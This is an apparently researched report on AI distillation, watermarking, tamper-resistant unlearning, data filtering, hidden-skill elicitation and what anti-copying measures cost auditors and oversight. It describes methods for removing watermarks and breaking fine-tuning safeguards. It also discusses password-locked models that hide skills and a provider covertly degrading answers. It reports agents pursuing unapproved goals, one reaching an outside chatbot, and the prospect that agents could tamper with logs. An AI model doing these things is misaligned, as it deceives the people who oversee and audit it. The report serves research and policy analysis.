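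*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) addresses stolen weights by building the mark into the model itself, so a thief who runs the model privately still produces marked text. When the researchers distilled two marked models into a Llama student, the test flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked models. A 1.4% error rate would be too high for judging a single document, but a tester can collect hundreds of documents from one model, which would make the difference clear.

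### Removing the mark

A copier can try to remove the mark after training. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time, on text written by people, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is weaker but still very strong evidence. Gu and colleagues found that students lost the ability to write marked text after fine-tuning on normal text. The two results are compatible because a trace too faint to detect in one answer can still be detected across thousands of predictions.

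Chang and colleagues found that the mark survived compression and further reinforcement learning. More training on unmarked answers made it harder to detect from the student's text, but it remained easy to find in the weights. A company could therefore make the test less reliable fairly easily by training its student on unmarked answers and keeping the weights private.

The copier can also paraphrase the answers before training on them. An ordinary paraphrase may keep enough of the wording to pass on some of the watermark, so *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) also describes a targeted version. The copier estimates which words the watermark makes more likely in each context, then makes the paraphrasing model avoid them. This takes more work than ordinary paraphrasing, and the estimates should be harder to make for longer contexts.

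There is also a theoretical limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that no watermark can be strong, meaning that nobody with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. Their proof makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- They can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
- They can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

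Without needing the watermark's key, the attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all good answers to the question. A usable watermark rarely flags unmarked text, so most good answers must test as unmarked, and the attacker's final version probably does too.

Both assumptions look reasonable for school mathematics, where a copier can check the result and a small model can reword the explanation. The second is less certain for a long hacking task, because changing one command may break everything after it.

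The usual defence of a watermark that a determined copier could remove is that removal takes time and money, but uncertainty is probably a better deterrent. Without the key, a copier can't check whether the mark is gone, and the provider may later develop a more sensitive test for a model the copier has already released. The cost of removal may be small. If clearing one answer took 100 small rewrites at a hundredth of a cent each, clearing a million answers would cost $10,000, a trivial sum for Alibaba.

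### Innocent explanations and forgeries

Even a perfect test would show only that a model had learned from marked text, not how the developer got the text. People post Claude's answers on public websites, and a company that trains on those pages could end up with the mark in its model without opening a Claude account. A developer might also buy a dataset without knowing that Claude wrote part of it. A more sensitive test will flag these developers more often.

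Someone could also frame a rival for copying. Gu and colleagues warned that an attacker could learn a model's mark and then produce damaging text that appears to come from that model. *DITTO* (2025) describes a way to do this. The attacker distils a student from the marked model, compares the student's probabilities with those it had before training, and adds the difference to another model's scores. That model then writes text with a forged mark. If the attacker put enough of this text in a public dataset, anyone who trained a model on it might appear to have copied the marked model. Forgery may not be necessary, because genuine answers from the marked model would have the same effect.

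Claude's mark also contains nothing that identifies the customer, so it can't connect a student model to the accounts that collected the data. Anthropic's account records connect a company to the answers but not to a finished model. The mark and the records would be much more convincing together, especially if the mark were strongest in the subjects that the accounts were used to ask about.

### Who can run the test?

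All the reliable tests need the secret key. The provider has good reason not to publish it, because anyone with the key could forge marked text or check whether they had removed the mark. But if only the provider can run the test, the company making the accusation also produces the evidence.

Outsiders can't do much without the key. In September, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test for watermarks to Claude Fable, using only the model's answers. The test found no watermark in ten different set-ups, although Anthropic states that the model carries one. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips contexts it has already seen. The test asks the model to copy a string of digits before making a choice. If the system also counts the prompt as seen, the choice that follows the digits is unmarked.

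A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable, but the model refused 44% of the requests, which made the planned result inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a pattern of about the same size. If an outsider can't reliably confirm the mark in the teacher, they can't detect the far weaker trace in a student. The same problem makes it harder for copiers to tell whether their data is marked.

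Anthropic has begun to let regulators, law enforcement, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups apply for access to a private detector. The detector estimates whether Claude helped to write a passage, not whether a student model was trained on Claude's output. To test a student model, an auditor would need to score hundreds of thousands of words in carefully chosen contexts and exclude the repetitions that cause false alarms.

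A trusted third party could run that test and keep the key secret from the public. Chang and colleagues' method allows for such an authorised auditor. The provider should have to hand over the key before anyone examines the suspect model, because a company that tried 1,000 keys and reported only the best one would probably find a match at the 0.001 level by luck.

### Tracing where a model's data came from

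A watermark provides evidence of copying only after it has happened, which may be too late for safety. The strongest test requires the student model's weights, and once a developer has published those, anyone can download the model and misuse it. A positive result might still support sanctions or a lawsuit, and the threat of either could discourage future copying.

Auditors could use the same tests to trace dangerous faults as well as theft. Suppose researchers discover such a fault in a widely used teacher. If its answers carried a watermark, an auditor could check which other models had trained on them and examine those first. This would be most useful for models with a common starting point, because subliminal learning can pass hidden traits between them. Developers might well cooperate, since many don't know exactly where their purchased data came from. Those who did could provide their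 weights and training data, which would make the test far more powerful.

Watermarks can also show whether a developer trained on the questions in a safety test, which would make a good score meaningless. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes marking the questions. The auditor then feeds them to the model and checks whether its predictions favour the green words. The organisation that writes the test holds the key, so it doesn't need permission from whoever built the teacher. But it has to mark the questions before releasing them, so the method doesn't work for the many safety tests already public.

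## Does making skills non-transferable help contain them?

A watermark can help trace a copied skill but can't undo the copying. Researchers have also tried to stop dangerous skills from spreading at all, often by changing a model's weights. Suppose a company serves a model that can help someone make a virus more infectious. People who want that skill to be "non-transferable" may mean any of three properties, each of which helps different people.

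| Property | In the biology example | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy out | Training a student on the model's answers doesn't give the student the skill | The public and the company | A laboratory that wants a small private version |
| Hard to train in | Someone who downloads a model without the skill can't add it by fine-tuning | The public | Vaccine researchers who want to adapt the model |
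| Hard to train away | A developer who discovers the skill can't remove it | Anyone who wants to misuse it | The developer and the public |

A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, altering a model's answers or hiding its reasoning traces makes its skills harder to copy, but doesn't stop anyone from fine-tuning an open-weight model on biology papers.

Dangerous skills are usually hard to train out of a model, though no developer would want them to be. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes capabilities as extremely hard to remove once a base model has them. Refusals are much less durable, and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove them. Someone who downloads a model with dangerous knowledge of biology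 can therefore remove its refusals without losing that knowledge.

### Locking a model to its intended use

The term "non-transferable" comes from work on protecting companies' property. Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to work on one kind of data and fail on others. Leaving out some scaling constants, their training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{allowed}} - \min\big(c,\; L_{\text{other}} \times D\big)$$

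$L_{\text{allowed}}$ is the network's error on the data it should handle, and $L_{\text{other}}$ is its error on everything else. $D$ measures how differently the network represents the two kinds of data internally. The minus sign rewards the network for failing on the excluded data, and the cap $c$ stops training from increasing that error indefinitely at the expense of the allowed task. Without $D$, the network could still recognise the excluded images and scramble only its final answer, which would be easy to undo.

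A network trained on digits over coloured backgrounds normally classifies 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly, but with this loss it classified only 14.7% correctly, not much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues also trained networks that worked only on images carrying a particular pattern, so whoever held the pattern could control who used the network. The survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) describes the reverse, a network that fails only when a secret trigger appears, as a way to prove ownership.

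A biology model might work the same way, answering questions about crop diseases and failing on human pathogens. But *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) points out that most of these studies only tested the locked network on the excluded data, without trying to fine-tune it. Their results therefore apply only to users who can't retrain the model.

*SOPHON* (2024) describes a way to train networks that keep their original ability but are hard to fine-tune for restricted tasks. Across seven such tasks and six network designs, fine-tuning a protected network took about as much work as training a new one from scratch, or more. That would be an excellent result for a large language model, which costs millions to train from scratch, but SOPHON's networks were small image models, which are cheap to train.

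### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried something similar on language models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, starts with unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge. This training pushes the model's internal activity towards random noise whenever it processes text about dangerous biology.

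TAR then makes the unlearning harder to reverse. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model would still fail. Roughly, it minimises

$$L_{\text{benign}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{bio}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first term keeps the model good at ordinary tasks, and the second rewards it for staying bad at dangerous biology after an average attack.

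Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. (Each step adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples.) The abstract of the 2025 conference version mentions only hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues found that much smaller changes to the tests could defeat TAR. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that the model scored near 25% after two of the original attacks and about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues reran these three attacks five times each with the same code, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

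An attacker needs to succeed only once, and an attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries. An average over many attacks is therefore a poor measure of safety. In addition, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings.

The researchers then investigated why some attacks failed. In the first few steps, TAR made the training signal so large that the attacker's updates seemed to wreck the model. Starting with smaller updates avoided this. An attack that increased the update size gradually over the first 100 steps instead of 30, then slowly reduced it, worked consistently.

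Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning the model on unrelated text, the material TAR was supposed to leave alone, largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. That text couldn't have taught it the dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. With an earlier version of TAR, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format raised its score above 45% without any training.

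Results from 2026 are no more encouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching for the most effective settings each time. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability. Every model reached more than 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with harmful requests.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its model scored only about 18% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answering in the wrong format.

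Defences did better against weaker attacks. When the attacker had at most 64 training steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that fine-tunes a model on messy data avoid accidentally removing the model's refusals, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants the refusals gone and can run the attack again with more data.

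*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have usually broken the best defences within several hundred steps.

### Never teaching the skill

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model has already acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead removed dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of those documents to a small classifier, which put back the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training,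 and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated knowledge.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the biology either, which suggests that filtering had prevented the models from learning it rather than just hiding it.

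This is less impressive in dollar terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each. An attacker could easily afford ten times as much. O'Brien and colleagues think the training data would be the larger obstacle. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material could be much harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitute O'Brien and colleagues used.

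That obstacle depends on whether attackers can copy the skill from another model. If a hosted model knew the biology and answered freely, attackers could use it to generate their training data. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 300 million tokens would cost $3,000. Providers' classifiers that block such answers therefore also protect filtered open-weight models.

AI could also reduce the other resources needed for an attack. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once a model can help with the engineering needed to bypass a safeguard, tamper resistance mostly amounts to increasing the resources an attacker needs.

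Filtering has a more basic weakness, because a model can use facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. Filtered models answered biology questions well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

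Rathi and Radford filtered more precisely, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Restoring the medical skill after token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after a leading unlearning method.

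The effect of filtering grew with model size in these experiments, but the largest model tested was far smaller than current frontier models. A larger model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, though developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such failures.

Biology is probably one of the easier cases for filtering, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in a fairly small set of documents. Hacking is harder to separate from defensive security, and filtering has worked poorly against general behaviors such as writing toxic text.

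### Using distillation to remove a skill

Copiers use distillation to acquire a model's skills, but a developer can also use it to produce a model that lacks a particular skill. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) applied unlearning to a teacher model, then trained a student with random starting weights on the teacher's outputs. The student learned the skills the teacher still displayed and mostly failed to learn those that unlearning had suppressed.

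A toy model with two weights shows why. Suppose one weight, $w$, performs the biology computation, and another, $g$, controls how much of the result reaches the answer. The strength of the visible skill is $g \times w$, and full strength is 3. Unlearning sets $g$ to 0 but leaves $w$ at 3. A fresh student distilled from this model starts with both weights small, say 0.1, and nothing in the teacher's outputs increases them.

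An attacker now trains each model towards full strength. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, each step makes these changes:

$$g \leftarrow g + 0.1\,(3-gw)\,w \qquad\qquad w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(3-gw)\,g$$

| Fine-tuning steps | Skill of the unlearned model | Skill of the fresh student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.31 |
| 14 | 3.00 | 2.81 |

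The two models look almost identical before the attack. But the unlearned model still has the skill and only has to regain access to it, while the student also has to learn the skill itself.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model that had learned English and Korean. For an ideal teacher, they used a model that had never seen Korean. They trained the bilingual model and a model with random weights to match the teacher's outputs, and both ended up behaving almost exactly like it. When they were then fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the one that started with random weights took about as long as the teacher did.

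This result counts against unlearning methods that only train a model to give the right outputs. Once the outputs are right, the training has nothing left to correct, even if the old skill is still in the weights.

A developer who wants to remove a skill usually has no ideal teacher, so the researchers repeated the experiment with teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. In one test, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to about 80%. Students distilled from unlearned teachers relearned the removed skills much more slowly than the teachers did, and some relearned almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

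Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It mixes the model's weights with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The model keeps its weights when $\alpha = 0$ and starts again from random ones when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. More damage removes more of the hidden skill but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power that retraining took. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

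Those figures come from models with 100 to 300 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model, UNDO slowed the recovery of dangerous biology and cyber knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as its original training used.

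Unlearning before distillation looks most practical for companies that already distil large models into smaller ones, because it would add little cost. The student would have to start from random or heavily damaged weights, because one that started from a base model already trained on the biology papers could keep a hidden version of the skill. The same is true of an outside copier's student, so a copy could be unsafe even if the teacher lacks the skill.

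### Keeping the skill on a server

The best argument for making a skill hard to copy is that a provider can control a skill that exists only in a model running on its own servers. It can log who asks about viruses, limit what they receive, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

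Making a skill non-transferable helps contain it only while the skill stays rare. If another developer releases an open-weight model with the same biology skill, for example, people who want to misuse that skill will use that model. At best, resistance to transfer then delays misuse in the same way that hardening an API does.

A provider could also keep the most dangerous knowledge outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering it out of the training data and putting it in a database that the model can consult only for trusted users. This would work because the filtered model can still use facts given in its prompt, although that ability is a weakness in an open-weight release. A vaccine laboratory could get help with a pathogen, while the provider logged each lookup and could end access the same day.

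This arrangement would still depend on security, since a trusted user could save the documents and a thief could steal the database. The arrangement also works better for facts than for practical judgement, which a model may learn from thousands of examples and can't simply look up.

### Finding a skill that the model hides

Resistance to training makes models harder to test. A model may fail a biology test because it lacks the skill or because it has learned not to show it. Evaluators try to find out which is true by prompting or training the model to show its full ability, a process called elicitation.

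Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide skills. Each model learned to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak one when it didn't, so an evaluator who didn't know the password would have seen a weak model. The password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and the training included many wrong passwords so that only the right one would work.

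Fine-tuning on a small number of good answers was often enough to reveal the hidden skill. An evaluator looking for a hidden skill may run exactly the same procedure as an attacker trying to recover an unlearned one. It works in both cases because the skill is still in the weights, and a little training makes it accessible again.

A model that resists fine-tuning therefore makes a clean test result less informative. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a biology skill. If fine-tuning would reveal such a skill 95% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to

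$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5} \approx 5\%$$

If the model resists fine-tuning and the test would reveal the skill only 30% of the time, the same negative result leaves a 41% chance that the model has the skill.

TAR created this problem in practice. An evaluator who used some of the original attack settings could have concluded that the model's biology knowledge was gone, but an evaluator or patient attacker who started the attack more gently would have found it.

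Filtering and distillation create less of a conflict, because they aim to leave the skill out of the weights. An evaluator can also check how fast the model learns the skill. If it learns biology much faster than a comparable model that was never trained on any, its weights probably already contained some. Lee and colleagues could make that comparison because their models were tiny, but for a frontier model, training the comparison model could cost millions.

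Few developers do even the basic test of fine-tuning a model adversarially before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

### Correcting a resistant model

A model that resists harmful training may also resist a later correction, because training algorithms work the same way whatever the purpose. If a method could stop every attacker who has a model's weights from teaching it new biology, it would probably also stop a university from correcting a dangerous mistake in the biology the model had already learned.

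TAR is little cause for concern in this respect, since anyone willing to adjust a few settings can retrain the model. But it had other side effects that a later user might want to fix. Qi and colleagues found that the newer version responded badly to harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

The evidence is more reassuring for filtered models. A model that knows little medicine can still learn when to refuse medical questions, though this depends on how its training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing about twice as many medical questions without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents did much worse and refused ordinary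 questions almost as often as medical ones.

The successful model seems to have learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, so a developer might be able to make a filtered model refuse all questions about pathogens. But filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so the developer might not be able to make one help with vaccines while refusing to help with weapons.

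### Private copies for defenders

Some defenders need a dangerous skill, or part of it, on their own computers. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA has to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus, but its customers may not want it to send their unpublished sequences to an AI provider. A small specialised model running on site would solve this, and the cheapest way to build one might be to distil a provider's strong model or fine-tune an open-weight one. Resistance to copying blocks distillation, and resistance to new training blocks fine-tuning.

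The provider could remove skills the company doesn't need, then distil the small model itself and license it to the company. Recognising a dangerous sequence, for example, doesn't require the ability to design one. This would be a good use of Lee and colleagues' method, though the company would then depend on the provider's prices and judgement about who counts as a defender. A university or a health ministry in a poorer country might find it harder to get a copy than a large American firm would.

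### Who can lift the resistance?

Whether resistance helps often depends on who can switch it off.

| Form of resistance | Who can lift it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A provider blocks copying through its API | The provider | It can make exceptions for auditors and defenders, or refuse to |
| A password or pattern unlocks the skill | Anyone who has it | One leak can unlock every copy |
| A released model's weights resist fine-tuning | Anyone who can break the defence | Honest users face the same obstacle as attackers |
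| Filtering keeps the skill out of the weights | Anyone with enough suitable data | Access to data matters more than access to the model |

The case for keeping a skill on a server assumes that the provider monitors its use and lets outsiders test it. A provider that did neither could avoid scrutiny by making the skill hard to transfer. The objection that this resistance makes a model harder to correct also depends on who controls the model. A developer can keep an unprotected version and make changes to that, but a hospital that has downloaded the protected version doesn't have this option.

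If a developer keeps the unprotected version, a thief who steals it gets the full skill. Filtering the training data avoids this risk because the developer never creates a version with the skill. Unlearning followed by distillation starts from a model that has the skill, so the developer has to delete or guard the original.

The table leaves out resistance that nobody intended. Greenblatt and colleagues knew their models' passwords because they had set them. If ordinary training produced a model that showed its biology skill only in response to some unknown cue, the developer would have no password and might not know the skill existed. Fine-tuning would be one of the few ways to find out, so a developer who plans to make a model resist fine-tuning should first fine-tune it to check for hidden skills.

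## What does resistance cost research, auditing and oversight?

A developer can test its own model for hidden skills before making it harder to retrain or copy. Outsiders have only the access the developer gives them, and most measures against copying reduce that access. This makes work harder for academics who experiment on commercial models and auditors who check those models for dangers. It also makes it harder for customers to find out why an AI agent did what it did on their computers.

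### Training on a company's answers

OpenAI's 2024 terms of use forbade customers from using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic has a similar rule. In June it wrote, "Using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic has since told developers that its terms and usage policy also prohibit "industrial-scale illicit distillation".

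None of this wording bans distillation outright. A linguist who trains a small model on Claude's answers to study how it phrases apologies isn't building a competitor, and providers mostly tolerate such work. The case is less clear when a university trains and publishes a general-purpose model, because even a small model that is good at school mathematics could replace a paid API for some customers. A cautious university lawyer might advise against the project even if the provider would never have objected. Nobody has counted the projects that researchers dropped for this reason.

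Resistance could hinder research on copying. Gudibande and colleagues needed ChatGPT's answers to show that models trained to imitate it had mostly learned its style, and Allouah and colleagues needed three commercial models to find out what a student model learns from summaries. If only the providers can run such experiments on frontier models, everyone else has to rely on their claims about how dangerous distillation is. Outside tests of altered answers already rely heavily on one small open-weight teacher model, partly because researchers need a teacher whose word probabilities they can change.

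Open-weight models are the best reply to this complaint. They are now good enough to serve as teachers in most academic work, and several of the best come from the companies accused of copying. But they can't replace Claude or GPT in research about those models. Providers would give up little by exempting non-commercial research in writing, since they already tolerate most of it, and academics would no longer have to guess whether their work is allowed.

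### Measurements that outsiders have lost

Providers restricted word probabilities because copiers could exploit them, but researchers used them too. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer to a prompt. If the API reports the probability of each word in a text that the researcher supplies, the researcher can multiply these together and get the figure from one request. Without the probabilities, the researcher has to keep asking until the answer turns up. The number of requests $n$ that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

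$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$, that is about 30,000 requests. The shortcut covers only one wording of the harmful answer, and a real study would have to consider many. Still, removing the probabilities forces honest researchers to send far more requests, so they look more like copiers.

Losing prefill, the ability to write the start of a model's reply, matters less. Testers used it to begin a reply with words such as "Sure, here is how" and see whether the model would still refuse. Attackers can no longer use prefill on recent Claude models either, so the test is much less useful unless someone steals the weights.

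Anthropic's rule against editing earlier turns affects a common kind of safety experiment. Suppose an agent reads an email about plans to replace it and then copies some files it was told to leave alone. To find out whether the email caused this, a researcher would change the email, keep everything else and run the last step again. Under the rule, the request either fails or goes through without the reasoning that came after the email. If it goes through, the two runs differ in both the email and whether that reasoning is present. The researcher could remove the reasoning from both runs, but would then be testing an agent that no longer has its earlier plans. A better workaround is to start new conversations with each version of the email and run both many times, which costs more.

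Reproducing someone else's result is also harder, because some Claude models tie hidden reasoning to the account that created it. If one university replays another's transcript, the API drops the hidden reasoning and continues without an error. Anthropic has documented this, but a team that missed the help page might not realise it had run a different experiment.

### Why a safety test looks like copying

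Auditors already had too little access before providers began to worry about distillation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that someone who can only send prompts has to work by trial and error. If 10,000 prompts produce nothing dangerous, the auditor still can't be confident about other prompts. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, examine its internal activity, or fine-tune it to bring out skills it doesn't show. The paper also argued that auditors should see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

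An auditor can work with a model's weights without having a copy of them. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let the auditor run approved operations on them. Companies could object that handing over weights is the surest way to lose a model, but this arrangement doesn't require it. A rigorous audit therefore depends on mostly different access from what a copier needs, which is a large number of the model's answers to keep.

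Most outside testers have neither, and work from ordinary accounts. A tester who asks 500 questions about dangerous subjects, each in 20 wordings, and collects 10 answers to every wording sends 100,000 requests. Repeating the test with a different system prompt brings the total to 200,000, more than the 150,000 or so exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The prompts follow a template, the tester saves every answer, and many prompts either ask the model to explain its reasoning or try to get past a refusal. A new account would also show two of the warning signs on the NSA, CISA and FBI list: immediate heavy use and "enterprise-scale throughput patterns".

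A low overall rate of false alarms gives testers little protection. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts, 1,000 of which belong to safety testers, and its detector wrongly flags half of the testers and nobody else. That is 500 false alarms in a million accounts, so the provider could truthfully report a rate of 0.05% while shutting out half of the testers. To reveal this, it would have to publish a separate rate for testers.

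There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Claude Fable refused many of the requests in Desyatirikov's watermark test, but any of several safeguards might have caused the refusals. Before the distillation campaigns, the image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its model reproduced film stills.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise not to sue is easy to make, because a company can limit it to people who follow published rules for disclosing what they find. Protecting accounts is harder, because copiers would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could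 vouch for testers, or that someone outside the company could review suspensions.

### Answers altered in secret

Testers know when they have been suspended, but they may not notice when a model covertly gives them worse help. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its help with building frontier language models, including work on training infrastructure, without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

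Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called Anthropic anti-science, and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and decided to make the restriction visible. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were already visible, because Fable displayed a notice when it passed a request to a weaker model.

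The safeguard targeted AI development in general, not only distillation. But three months later, the federal agencies recommended something similar for suspected copiers. If the provider wrongly suspects an auditor, the auditor will measure a different model from the one customers use.

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a hacking test. Its new model scores 53% for ordinary customers and 48% for a flagged auditor, a loss of the same size as antidistillation sampling caused in school mathematics at a mild setting. The auditor reports that the model is below the threshold. To discover the mistake, they would need a second account that the provider had not flagged, and enough attempts on each to tell the scores apart. With $n$ attempts per account and scores near 50%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about

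$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With 400 attempts on each account, the typical chance difference is 3.5 percentage points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance. It takes 1,800 attempts on each account to reduce the typical chance difference to a third of that gap. Opening a second account under another name would also look exactly like what copiers do.

Copiers are much better placed than auditors to notice secret alterations. They have many accounts to compare, and the agencies describe Chinese companies using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". The alterations may therefore mislead auditors for longer than they mislead the companies they are aimed at.

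Secretly giving worse answers wastes a copier's money only until the copier checks them. An auditor can deal with a gap left by an open refusal far more easily than with a wrong number. A provider that insists on secrecy could still tell every affected account about the worse answers after, say, three months. Auditors could then discard the data, and copiers would learn only what they had already had time to find out.

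Secrecy also makes it hard to audit the defence itself. Libon and colleagues warn that companies may use such defences to justify regulatory compliance, even though neither the companies nor outside auditors can know whether the defence would work against a more capable copier than the one originally tested.

### Who still sees the reasoning?

Reasoning traces have become one of the main ways to notice when an AI agent misbehaves. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that a monitor can read a model's traces for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They considered the method imperfect and fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

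Recent incidents support them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation non-profit METR, reports that agents left plenty of evidence in traces and logs when they pursued goals their supervisors wouldn't approve of, including hacking other companies. In one case he cites, an OpenAI agent found an indirect route to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein adds that agents might learn to tamper with such records, so companies should secure the systems that store and display them.

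OpenAI's monitors could read reasoning traces that are hidden from its customers. Whether a defence against distillation weakens this kind of oversight depends on when it changes the trace.

| Measure | What the developer's monitor reads | What customers and outside testers read |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or summarising the finished trace | The full trace | A summary, or nothing |
| Rewriting the finished trace | The full trace | The rewritten trace |
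| Changing word choices while the model writes the trace | The changed trace | The changed trace, or a summary of it |
| Retraining the model to write traces that teach less | A trace that may explain less | The same trace, or a summary of it |

Hiding a finished trace from customers doesn't affect the developer's own monitoring. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it monitored for misbehaviour whenever outside customers' requests involved tools, and that this used significant computing power. Such monitoring gives customers some protection even though they never see the traces.

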